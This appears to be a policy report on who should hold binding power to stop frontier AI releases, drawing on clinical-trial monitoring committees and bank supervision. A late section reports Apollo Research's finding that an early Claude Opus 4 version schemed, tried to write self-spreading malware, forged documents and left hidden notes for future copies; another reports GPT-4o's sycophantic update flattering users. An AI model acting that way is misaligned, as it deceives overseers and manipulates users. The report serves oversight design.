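Supporters of a binding power worry most about the company that answers every criticism and then releases the model anyway. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for a power to stop such a release. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control in this sense.

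Rosenbacke and colleagues object to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack. The bank does not pay the supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. The supervisor's orders are also binding, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. They argue that an evaluator with only a desk in the building and the right to publish is therefore an auditor, and "an audit arrives after the training run". The point about money does not apply to METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, but METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

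### A stop written into a contract

The proposed remedy could start without a new law. Each developer would sign a contract that placed a supervisory team inside the company, with an employee's access. The participating developers would pay for all the teams through a common fund, which an independent body would run. One person would hold the power to stop. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The power would cover a short, published list of actions:

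- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous AI agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing

Suppose the team found, a month before a release, that users could easily bypass the safeguards that stop the model from helping to make a biological weapon. It would first raise this with a named senior person at the company, then with the board of directors, and then with the independent body. Each step would have a time limit, so the company could not stall until the release date had passed. If nobody resolved the concern, the supervisor could stop the release. If the danger was too urgent for these steps, the supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend.

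The contract would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long a stop lasts, and it would give the company a fast right of appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would do so publicly, by name and with reasons. Supervisors would record their decisions not to act so that others could review them. They would serve fixed terms, declare their interests, take technical advice from outside the company, and wait for a period before taking a job at the company. The stops on training and release would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed.

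Rosenbacke and colleagues present all this as a later stage. For now they ask each developer only to record its decisions, name who holds each power, publish how long each new system took to build and to check, and state which checks it must finish before the next major step, all of which it can do alone. They leave many of the contract's details open. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, though this interest bears more on their record-keeping proposals than on the power to stop a release.

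The proposal omits some details that determine whether the design is binding. It requires overrides to be public but does not specify who may make them. If the company's own board could override a stop, the supervisor could do little more than give advice that the company must answer in public. The supervisor would have a veto only if overriding it required someone outside the company.

The independent body also has two incompatible roles. Under its draft terms, five to seven people would judge whether companies have given adequate public answers about who holds control, but they would not evaluate models and could not stop anything. Yet the contract makes the same body the final venue for unresolved safety disputes and lets it extend an emergency halt. It could not do that well without technical staff and access to the model, so the contract needs a larger body or a different one.

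The contract should also specify how a stop ends. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviewed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specified when a stopped system may resume. A supervisor who blocks a release should have to state, on the same day, what the company must show to have the block lifted, because otherwise a hold could become a ban that nobody decided to impose.

### A board with binding votes

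An independent board could instead hold the power to stop a release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) outlines such a board for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts and get its powers from an act of Congress.

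She compares it with two American nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Department of Energy, which must respond to its recommendations but can reject them, much as a developer could under the middle position. Her board would be closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes rules that nuclear operators have to follow.

The board would vote before a model's main training run, after that run, before the project used the model internally, and before anyone gave the model access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse does not list public release as a checkpoint, but the same vote could easily precede one.

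If the evidence is unclear, the board's rule stops the project, whereas the contract lets the release go ahead unless the supervisor acts. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the rule is likely to cause pauses, because she thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years, because engineers know roughly how to calculate it. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate the chance that a model escapes human control, so a board that demanded such a number would stop nearly every release. A critic could fairly call that a moratorium. It may be the right choice for a model whose failure nobody could reverse, but a legislature should make that choice openly rather than leave it hidden in a voting rule.

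Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and keep it out of decisions such as how to negotiate with a rival country. She concedes that the two are hard to separate, since members who fear a rival may accept more risk without noticing. A board overseeing several private companies would face the same pressure and have more models to judge than one overseeing a single project.

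### A regulator that acts on evaluators' findings

The third possible holder of this power is a public authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one version, called "release gate regulation". Independent bodies, including government institutes, would test a model, and a regulator would use the results to decide whether to authorise its release. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Most refusals would therefore delay a release until the developer met certain conditions. Belfield puts the gate last in a sequence that starts with lighter duties, such as notifying the government before a large training run.

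Amodei, the head of a leading developer, proposed a similar power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if it finds unacceptable risks based on third-party assessment, and compared this to how aviation regulators treat aircraft. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

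The company's accompanying policy framework offers legislators a set of options. In one, Anthropic (2026) would let an agency act only on listed violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

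The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. To guard against abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek each of these remedies in court, with temporary orders for imminent dangers.

They could also forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of the risk. That would limit political interference but give evaluators much more influence. If a qualified evaluator with proper access wrongly cleared a model, and the developer agreed, the agency would have no grounds to act even if its own staff thought the model was dangerous. A developer would gain even more from finding a lenient evaluator than it does under advisory arrangements.

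OpenAI proposed a weaker gate in the same month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the company's blueprint, which would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Khan concludes that the gate would bind only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. A deadline is sensible, but the centre could not stop a release even if it finished on time and found a serious danger.

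Strict rules can also benefit large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework would spare most start-ups, because it would exempt developers with no more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue unless they spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The criticism is more convincing when applied to companies just above either threshold, which would find the fixed costs of oversight harder to absorb than the largest developers would.

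### Bank supervisors and Credit Suisse

Banking supervision provides one important argument for a power to stop a release. Supervisors mostly use mild powers, such as letters and warnings, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that these work because the bank knows an order could follow. If so, a power to stop a release would do most of its good without anyone using it, because companies would take earlier objections more seriously. The argument is plausible, but the history of banking does not prove it, because people also trust banks due to deposit insurance and central banks.

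Credit Suisse complicates this argument. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad powers over the bank, used many of them, and had expressed concerns for years. But it never used its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that it also needed stronger powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them.

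The FINMA case may be less relevant to AI than it seems. Taking away a large bank's licence can set off the panic that supervisors exist to prevent, so a supervisor has good reason to hesitate. Delaying an unreleased model is much less drastic. The company loses income and perhaps its lead, but no customer depends on the product yet. A supervisor should therefore find it easier to stop a release than to close a bank. Once the model is released, hospitals and businesses may rely on it, and the supervisor's position starts to resemble FINMA's. This is a good reason to stop a model before its release rather than after.

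Bank supervisors have another advantage over AI evaluators, because they can enforce a published minimum capital ratio. An outsider checks each bank's ratio, and the supervisor steps in when it falls below the minimum. Khan points out that there are no agreed measures of loss of control or of AI's ability to improve itself. An AI supervisor would have to rely more on judgement, which is easier for a company to dispute.

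### Leaving the contract

A contractual stop is weakest when a company most wants to escape it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure itself, or move the work to another country. They want the contract to specify what happens in that case, and suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with companies that have no supervisor. They still expect this arrangement to bind only willing companies, and see the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write a law.

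Their own historical example shows that the contract would need to make developers lose something they need if they left. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which the city's banks settled payments, examined its members when rumours spread. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. The banks had agreed to this supervision, as AI developers would, but they needed their membership, whereas a developer that left a supervision contract would lose little unless its suppliers or customers cared.

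If a company had to give six months' notice to withdraw, and withdrawing did not lift a stop already in force, it could not leave just to release one model. It could still break the contract and pay damages, so the damages would have to exceed what it stood to earn from an early release.

Governments have more leverage over developers because frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield would let companies accumulate those chips only if they accepted regulation, and would deny chip imports to countries without an approved system. He acknowledges that this works less well if better algorithms reduce the need for chips, or if companies can spread training over many sites. It also works better before training than at release, because by the time an evaluator objects to a finished model, the company already has the chips, and withholding more would affect only its next model.

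A statute would be harder to get out of than a contract, but also harder to obtain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers US state bills up to June 2026, reports that the most pro-regulatory versions made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### Signing first

A developer that accepts a stop when its rivals do not may fall behind while they release similar models. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) raised this worry about companies that withdraw a dangerous model from the market. To address it, the proposed contract takes effect only once it has enough signatures, as many treaties do.

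That protects the companies that sign from one another, but its effect depends largely on which companies sign. Five cautious signatories would achieve little if the developer with the most capable model stayed out. The companies whose releases most need stopping are also the least willing to accept a stop, and if the contract required their signatures, any of them could keep it from taking effect by refusing to sign. A national law would cover all the developers in one country, though not their foreign competitors.

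Going first is also less of a disadvantage for releases than for training. A company that must delay a release by a month loses some sales, but it can keep training its next model and using the current one internally, so it need not lose its research lead. For the same reason, a release stop does nothing about a model that is already dangerous inside the company. The proposed list covers part of that gap by including large training runs and agents that leave the sandbox.

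### Daring to use it

People can fail to stop something even when stopping it is easy. Perez describes a man who fell on a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Unlike those riders, an AI supervisor would be trained and paid to act, but would also face a company with lawyers, impatient customers and a good chance of being right.

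A supervisor would find it easier to act if it also had powers short of stopping a release. O'Brien and colleagues list several restrictions that a developer can place on a model without shutting it down, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use it, or removing a feature. Their list is meant for models already on the market, but a supervisor could adapt it by allowing a release to a small group of customers while the company repaired a safeguard. This works only while the company controls access, so it wouldn't work for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

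Allowing short stops also helps, because someone with incomplete evidence could act without having to justify months of delay. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but keeping it halted would take increasingly senior approval. The person who stopped it might have to send a written justification within the hour, and a credible threat would reach the board a few hours later. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that staff might use this power for sabotage, and suggests that they could instead request a pause and have a specialist team quickly review the request.

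Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to show that the stop works, either by using it or by testing it in front of an independent observer. Until then, they regard it as "a claim, not a fact". They warn against judging a supervisor by the number of stops, since a high number could reflect either a vigilant supervisor or poor safety work earlier on. A better measure is how many decisions the company changed after a challenge. A supervisor could also stop too often, and how serious that is depends on how often evaluators are wrong.

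### Who supervises the supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is "no last checker, only the next one". Their independent body would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and would dissolve after two years if no developer or investment fund took part. Such disclosure is a weak check on an evaluator who can block a product worth billions, for the same reasons it is a weak check on developers.

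Public bodies offer stronger checks. The president appoints the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. The options Anthropic published include court approval for each remedy and equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. Perez recounts that days later, the US government used export controls to halt access to two of the company's models without disclosing a specific national-security finding, which shows why Anthropic had reason to want such rules.

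A private evaluator answers to no electorate or legislature, and a court could judge only whether it had kept to its contract, so it is the least suitable of the three to hold an unlimited veto. It is better suited to a short one, because its staff already work inside the company and may notice a danger before any official does. The evaluator could stop a release for a few days on its own authority, but would then have to persuade a board, a regulator or a court to extend the stop.

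## What happened when sponsors and developers rejected advice

An advisory system is probably enough if sponsors nearly always take good advice, but the case for a binding power is much stronger if they take it only when it suits them. Few cases of rejected advice are public, and the consequences depend on why the committee objected. Continuing a trial after a committee advises stopping for futility mostly wastes money and patients' time, while continuing after it advises stopping for safety may injure or kill people. The best-documented rejections in medicine concern futility, but an evaluator who objects to the release of an AI model is usually worried about safety.

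### Two companies that carried on

In 2017 Argos Therapeutics, a US biotechnology company, was testing a kidney-cancer treatment made from each patient's own immune cells. Its trial, ADAPT, had enrolled 462 patients whose cancer had spread. Two-thirds received the new treatment along with the standard drug, sunitinib, and the rest started on sunitinib alone. The final analysis was due after 290 deaths. The monitoring committee reviewed the data in February, when three-quarters of those deaths had occurred.

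Argos Therapeutics' *Argos Reports Interim Results Of The ADAPT Trial* gives a hazard ratio of 1.10, which means the death rate was roughly 10% higher in the treated group than in the control group. This was above the futility boundary of 0.98 set in the trial's plan. For the treatment to succeed, far more of the remaining deaths would have had to occur in the control group than in the treated group. The committee advised the company to stop the trial, but noted that patients generally tolerated the treatment well.

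Argos' share price fell by more than 66%, according to BioPharma Dive. The company kept the trial going anyway, after consulting the two doctors who led it. It argued that the committee had looked too early. Half the patients had been followed for less than 20 months, more than half were still alive, and the treatment was supposed to work by building lasting immune memory. Argos then analysed the first third of patients to enrol, who had generally been in the trial longest, and found a more encouraging result.

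| Analysis | Median survival, treated group | Median survival, control group | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, February 2017 | 27.7 months | 32.4 months | 1.10 (0.83–1.46) |
| First third enrolled, analysed after the committee's advice | 30.1 months | 22.2 months | 0.88 (0.56–1.36) |
| All patients, April 2018 | 28.2 months | 31.2 months | 1.10 (0.85–1.42) |

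The company chose this subgroup after it knew the overall result, and the confidence interval included both a large benefit and real harm. Argos also reported that, among patients who had received at least seven doses, those with stronger immune responses lived longer. But a patient has to survive long enough to receive seven doses, and people in better health may respond more strongly to any such treatment. Neither finding was good evidence that the committee was wrong.

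Scrip's *Argos Not Stopping Cancer Vaccine Study Despite Futility* (2017) reported that analysts were sceptical. Argos later said that the FDA supported its plan to continue. Fourteen months after the committee's review, another 51 patients had died and the hazard ratio was still 1.10. The company had by then proposed four main measures of survival instead of one. It had enough data to calculate three, and none was favourable. Argos ended the trial and announced that it expected to lose its Nasdaq listing within days (Argos Therapeutics, 2018).

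The committee was right, but ignoring its advice probably did little harm to patients. Enrolment had closed in 2015, so the decision exposed no new patients to the treatment, and most of the cost fell on the company and its shareholders.

The committee monitoring Celsion's OPTIMA trial stopped short of telling the company to end it, although the trial is often grouped with ADAPT. OPTIMA tested a chemotherapy drug in heat-sensitive capsules on people with liver cancer. All 554 patients had a procedure that destroys tumours with heat, which was also meant to release the drug where it was needed. At the second planned review, in July 2020, the result was 0.903, just past the futility boundary of 0.900. Celsion (2020) announced that the committee had advised it to "consider stopping" but had left the decision to the company because the result was uncertain. The committee had no safety concerns.

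Three weeks later, Celsion's *Ongoing Analysis of Unblinded Study Data* (2020) announced that the company would keep following the patients. The company had noticed that 26 consecutive deaths between September 2019 and March 2020 did not fit the pattern of the others. Without them, the results looked much like those of the earlier study that inspired the trial. Eight later deaths also favoured the drug by six to two.

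These were weak reasons. A company can improve almost any disappointing result by leaving out the worst months. If the two groups were the same size and the drug did nothing, a split at least as favourable as six to two would happen about one time in seven. Celsion's better argument was that hospitals in China and Vietnam, which supplied 37% of the patients, had joined 12 and 18 months after the trial began, so their results might not have matured. The company also sent its data to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for independent analysis, and its chief executive admitted that the outcome might not change. By February 2021, Celsion had decided to stop following the patients, and its chief executive called OPTIMA "a single disappointing study" (Celsion, 2021).

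A sponsor can have sound reasons to doubt a finding of futility, as the later dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab suggests. But Argos and Celsion also had strong financial reasons to hope the finding was wrong. Argos depended heavily on one treatment, and Celsion had already paid most of its trial's costs, so waiting would cost it little more. An AI developer with a finished model is in a similar position because it has already paid for training and earns most of its return only after release.

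### Advice to stop for safety

Sponsors have sometimes acted quickly on evidence of harm. In 1993 the CHESS trial was testing an antibody against sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An interim analysis showed a strong trend towards more deaths among treated patients, and the trial ended the next day. The company was also testing the antibody in children with a related infection. It suspended enrolment in that trial and asked the FDA to look at the children's results. The agency preferred not to see them while the trial was unfinished, and suggested that the trial's own committee review the data from both studies. The committee recommended continuing the children's trial. An official described the case at a public FDA meeting (2001).

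In December 2006, Pfizer followed its monitoring committee's advice to stop a trial, although it had a lot of money at stake. The trial was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 people. The committee had found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 among the others. Pfizer halted the trial the day the committee recommended it and abandoned the drug, so a committee with a veto could hardly have stopped the trial sooner.

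In these cases the evidence was fairly clear, and a company that ignored it would have risked lawsuits and a confrontation with regulators. RESOLVD, a pilot study of drugs for heart failure, was more contentious. Its 769 patients took candesartan, a newer drug, or enalapril, an established type of treatment, or both. In June 1997 the monitoring committee unanimously recommended ending the study at once. Janice Pogue and Salim Yusuf, of the centre that coordinated the study, wrote an account from the perspective of the people who received the advice (in DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, 2006).

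About 15% of the patients taking candesartan, with or without enalapril, had died or gone into hospital with heart failure, compared with 6.4% of those taking enalapril alone. However, only 109 patients were taking enalapril alone, and the 6.4% was seven people. A few more cases among them would have narrowed the gap considerably.

The study's leaders disagreed with the recommendation, arguing that the study was too small to settle the matter and that a committee making many comparisons should expect some to look alarming by chance. They asked for a meeting, but the monitoring committee refused and stood by its advice. The leaders then convened a panel of outside researchers with experience of heart-failure trials. The panel saw no clear evidence of harm, but said that nobody should lightly overturn a unanimous recommendation and found no compelling reason to do so here. The leaders accepted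 the recommendation, and the study ended about four weeks early.

The committee therefore prevailed without a veto, but only after 33 days, slightly longer than the time its advice saved. If candesartan was harming patients, they were exposed to it for an extra month while the experts argued. Pogue and Yusuf blame the lack of a charter. Nobody had agreed on the committee's role, what evidence would justify stopping, or how to settle a dispute. Their later charters specify that a committee is advisory and should speak to the study's chair before formally recommending a stop. They also allow for additional experts.

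These steps are sensible, but none sets a deadline or protects patients while the dispute continues. An AI developer could similarly spend a month consulting experts while its model was already on sale, unless an objection triggered a short automatic pause.

### When the sponsor is more cautious

Sponsors also overrule their committees by stopping trials sooner than advised. ALLHAT, a trial sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, compared three newer drugs for high blood pressure with an older, cheaper diuretic. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman report that patients taking one of the newer drugs, doxazosin, had twice the risk of heart failure, and that doxazosin was very unlikely to do better than the diuretic on the trial's main measure. The monitoring committee still narrowly favoured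 continuing. The Institute then convened a second group, which unanimously recommended stopping doxazosin, and followed that group's advice.

The same Institute sponsored the Women's Health Initiative, which tested whether hormones prevented disease in women after the menopause. One part, which gave women oestrogen with progestin, ended in 2002 on the committee's unanimous advice. In late 2003 the committee split over another part, which tested oestrogen alone. According to NIH, some members wanted to stop the pills, while others wanted to continue and send participants a letter that clearly described the risk of stroke. On 2 February 2004, NIH decided to stop the pills.

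The committee had given NIH two different answers, so NIH did not reject its advice. NIH stopped the pills about a year before the trial was due to end. Its *WHI Study Finds No Heart Disease Benefit* reported that oestrogen increased the risk of stroke and of blood clots in the legs, had no effect on coronary heart disease, and reduced hip fractures. The decision looks reasonable, though a woman more worried about hip fractures than strokes might have disagreed.

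Split votes are very common when a committee considers ending a trial, according to DeMets and colleagues, so a binding power needs a rule for resolving them. If ALLHAT's committee had had the final say on both stopping and continuing treatment, a narrow majority would have kept patients on doxazosin. A one-way veto avoids this problem because it lets the evaluator block a release but never compel one. The rule would still have to specify whether one member's objection is enough to block a release or a majority is needed.

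Second panels have also confirmed advice to stop. When the committee for CARET, a trial of beta carotene for preventing cancer, recommended ending the trial, the National Cancer Institute convened a second panel. The panel agreed, and the Institute ended the trial. DeMets and colleagues still regard second committees as generally undesirable, because appointing one suggests a lack of confidence in the first. That objection is weaker if the charter provides for a second panel from the start.

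The sponsors' interests probably help explain why these cases differed from those of Argos and Celsion. The two companies needed their drugs to work and gave them more time, while NIH had no product to sell and stopped even when its committees were divided or leaned towards continuing. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only a handful of trials and only the government trials had found evidence of harm. AI developers' incentives are much closer to the drug companies'.

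### A regulator that had not seen the results

Regulators can overrule a committee too. The ATMOSPHERE trial tested Novartis's drug aliskiren in people with chronic heart failure, who took aliskiren, enalapril, or both. In December 2011 another aliskiren trial, in patients with diabetes and kidney or heart disease, ended because the drug's harms outweighed any benefit. A German regulator then asked ATMOSPHERE's committee how aliskiren was affecting the trial's diabetic patients.

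*Challenges to Data Monitoring Committees When Regulatory Authorities Intervene* (Swedberg, Borer and colleagues, 2016) is the committee members' account of what happened. They would not share the unblinded results because they feared wider access would damage the trial, but they reviewed the safety data more often and looked more closely at diabetic patients. In January 2013, with data on 6,381 patients, they unanimously advised Novartis to continue. The next month a group of European regulators, who had not seen ATMOSPHERE's results, told the company to take all diabetic patients off aliskiren. Novartis had expressed confidence in the committee, but it complied with the regulators. The trial lost so much data that it had to run for an extra year.

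The final results showed no sign that aliskiren affected patients with diabetes differently. They also showed no significant difference between the three treatments, so patients who stopped taking aliskiren probably lost little. Swedberg and colleagues accept that the regulators' concern was reasonable but argue that regulators should usually rely on the committee when evidence from other trials is not decisive.

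That conclusion comes from one side of the dispute, and the regulators were responsible for patients whose data they could not see. But the case illustrates a danger of binding power, because the people who could give an order had less evidence than the people who could only advise. A government body that stopped an AI release because a similar model had caused harm could make the same mistake. This would be less likely if it first had to hear from an evaluator who had tested the new model.

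### A trial that ended for commercial reasons

In 2000, the sponsor of the CONVINCE trial famously acted alone in ending it two years early, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it rejected a committee's advice. The trial compared Covera, a slow-release form of the blood-pressure drug verapamil, with two standard treatments in 16,602 patients at 661 centres in 15 countries. The lead researcher, Henry Black, told the Associated Press that the company had spent around $50 million and gave only "commercial reasons" for stopping.

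The trial's original sponsor, G.D. Searle, had become part of Pharmacia that year, and Black thought the merger was largely responsible for the early stop. In HealthDay's *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short* (2003), he said that only the monitoring board had known the interim results and that the company would have continued if it had seen them. He believed the trial was within a few cases of showing that verapamil was better. The trial's main paper, *Principal Results of the Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation* (2003), however, concluded that the trial had not shown verapamil to be even equivalent to the standard treatments.

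Two editors of *JAMA*, the medical journal that published the paper, condemned the decision as unethical. Patients had accepted risks and inconvenience to help answer a question, and the company left it unanswered. A committee with a veto could not have prevented this, because a veto cannot force a company to keep funding a trial. An AI developer could likewise end an outside evaluation before the evaluator found anything awkward. To guard against that, the contract would have to let the evaluator finish the work, or at least publish its findings so far.

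### How often sponsors reject advice

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often sponsors reject their committees' advice. Committees are common. *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data* (Eckstein, 2019) reports a review of 294 trials from leading medical journals, which suggests that about 81% of them had one. Nearly all the committees' recommendations stay private because committees and sponsors keep interim results confidential while a trial is running.

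Most of the advice is also easy to accept. Cytel's *Preserving Trial Integrity After Receiving an Unanticipated IDMC Recommendation* (2023), written by a statistician whose company supports monitoring committees, says most recommendations are expected, such as continuing without changes. A survey that counted all recommendations would therefore find a very high acceptance rate, but would show little about how sponsors behave when advice is expensive to follow. A more useful survey would count only recommendations to stop or substantially change a trial, and would separate those based on safety from those based on futility.

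The known cases are a biased sample. Argos and Celsion were both publicly traded, and a publicly traded company that hides important trial results may face a securities fraud claim. A private company or a university might reject the same advice without announcing it. Bitter disputes are also more likely than quiet ones to end up in books and journals. DeMets and colleagues drew their 29 case studies largely from trials that the editors and their colleagues knew, and the contributors had often taken part in those trials.

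Smaller refusals are probably the hardest to find. Cytel gives examples of unexpected advice short of ending a trial, such as meeting again after three months instead of six, or no longer enrolling a group of patients with poor odds. A sponsor could reject either without anyone outside noticing. Quick compliance with safety advice may also go unreported when the drug is obscure. The public cases show that sponsors sometimes reject advice, but nobody can calculate a rate from them.

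AI has a similar problem, since the Belfer Center's count of unanswered findings cannot separate rejected advice from quiet repairs.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

The closest AI equivalent to a committee's advice to stop came in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company gave Apollo Research an early version of the model to test for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the technical report it published at release, that Apollo found such frequent scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the early version, either to the public or inside the company.

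In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. The tests also put the model in unusual situations designed to bring out such behaviour, so they were better evidence of what it might do than of how often customers would see it.

Anthropic largely agreed with the diagnosis. Its own staff had found the early version much too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. The company worked on the problem and released a later version in May 2025, which Apollo had not formally assessed. Anthropic relied on its own tests of both versions and said it was fairly confident that the released model was not substantially more worrying than Claude Sonnet 3.7,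 which was already on the market.

Apollo's advice concerned an early version of the model that Anthropic did not release to the public. Anthropic changed the model before selling it, so it did not simply override Apollo, but it also decided for itself whether the changes were good enough. A veto over the early version would not have changed that unless it had also required Apollo to test the repaired model. In practice, a right to retest may be more useful to an evaluator than a veto.

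A retest would have taken time, and Anthropic could fairly argue that its staff understood the fault better than Apollo did. A drug company that has just corrected a manufacturing error could argue the same, yet a regulator may still want to check the result. When an evaluator has advised against deploying a model at all, a delay of a week or two for a retest seems modest.

The evidence also depends heavily on companies' openness. In this case, Anthropic chose to publish advice that embarrassed it. A developer that received the same warning but left it out of its system card might look safer, and anyone counting rejected advice would miss that warning.

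### OpenAI's testers and the sycophantic update

OpenAI overruled a warning from people inside the company just as easily when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an account of what had gone wrong in early May.

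Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. It released the model on the basis of the favourable results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

These testers were not external evaluators, and a vague sense that something was off is far from a formal recommendation against release. Few people would want a single tester's unease to block a product. Still, OpenAI made a mistake similar to Argos', because both companies had mixed evidence and acted on the part that favoured going ahead. Argos trusted a hopeful theory despite bad numbers, while OpenAI relied on good numbers even though its experts were worried.

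An outside evaluator with the power to delay the release briefly could have asked for a test of the behaviour that bothered the testers. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and other results looked good. This commitment is useful, but OpenAI itself decides how to apply it.

OpenAI could also undo this release quickly because the model ran on its own servers. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, so leaving the model up for even a few days mattered.

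### Microsoft's test in India

A power to approve releases has no effect if the developer doesn't ask for approval. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint safety board to review new models before release. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model, but later acknowledged that it had.

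The companies had created the board themselves, so this was not an external evaluation, and neither was the work of OpenAI's testers. Microsoft's failure came before the board had given any advice to reject, when the company treated a test on members of the public as not needing review. A developer could avoid an outside evaluator's veto in the same way, by calling a release a preview, an experiment or a limited trial.

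Drug companies have less room to do this, because a trial in patients generally needs permission before it starts, whatever the company calls it. An AI contract or law could come close to this rule by defining a release as the first time anyone outside the developer, except the evaluators, uses the model. It would also need a way to discover unapproved tests, since in this case the public learned of the test only through the press, long after it happened.

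## Who pays and appoints the evaluator

A developer that could not avoid an evaluator's veto could still choose an evaluator unlikely to use it. The committees that monitor clinical trials are not a very reassuring precedent. A company running a trial usually picks the committee's members itself, or lets the trial's steering committee pick them, and pays the members for their time and expenses. In government trials, the funding agency normally appoints them.

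Company-paid committees have worked in medicine partly because their members seldom need the money. Most are professors or hospital doctors who would lose only a modest fee if the company never asked them back, and the fee does not depend on what they recommend. An evaluator whose whole income came from three or four AI developers would have much more to lose by displeasing one of them.

### Conflict rules and the committee's statistician

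Under the FDA's 2006 guidance, sponsors should check proposed members for conflicts of interest. People with a large financial stake in the result should not serve, nor should doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial. The guidance also counts strong views about a treatment as a possible conflict, since someone who has spent years promoting or attacking a drug may struggle to judge its results fairly.

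The statistician who prepares the closed report needs independence too. Members see the data only as the statistician presents it, and choices such as which side effects to group together can make a danger easier or harder to notice. The statistician also knows the results while the company is still making decisions about the trial. The FDA therefore prefers someone from outside the company. If an employee does the job, the company should keep that person from helping to run the trial.

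Merck's VIGOR trial came before this advice and went against most of it. The trial compared Vioxx, a new painkiller, with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to find out whether Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds. According to NPR's *Timeline: The Rise and Fall of Vioxx* (2007), the trial's safety board knew in November 1999 that 79 of roughly 4,000 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 in a naproxen group of about the same size. A month later the risk was still about twice as high with Vioxx, and the board voted to continue the trial.

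The board's reason was that the trial had no placebo group, so members could not tell whether Vioxx was damaging hearts or naproxen was protecting them. They did ask Merck to plan an analysis of the heart data before the trial ended. But the chair reportedly disclosed in February 2000 that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. He also reportedly agreed to consult for the company for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day.

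A Merck statistician prepared the board's interim analyses and later became an author of the trial's published paper. Merck's plan was to stop counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and the paper left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients during that month. The Merck authors replied that the plan had fixed the date in advance. That defence would have been much stronger if nobody at Merck had known the interim results when the company chose the date.

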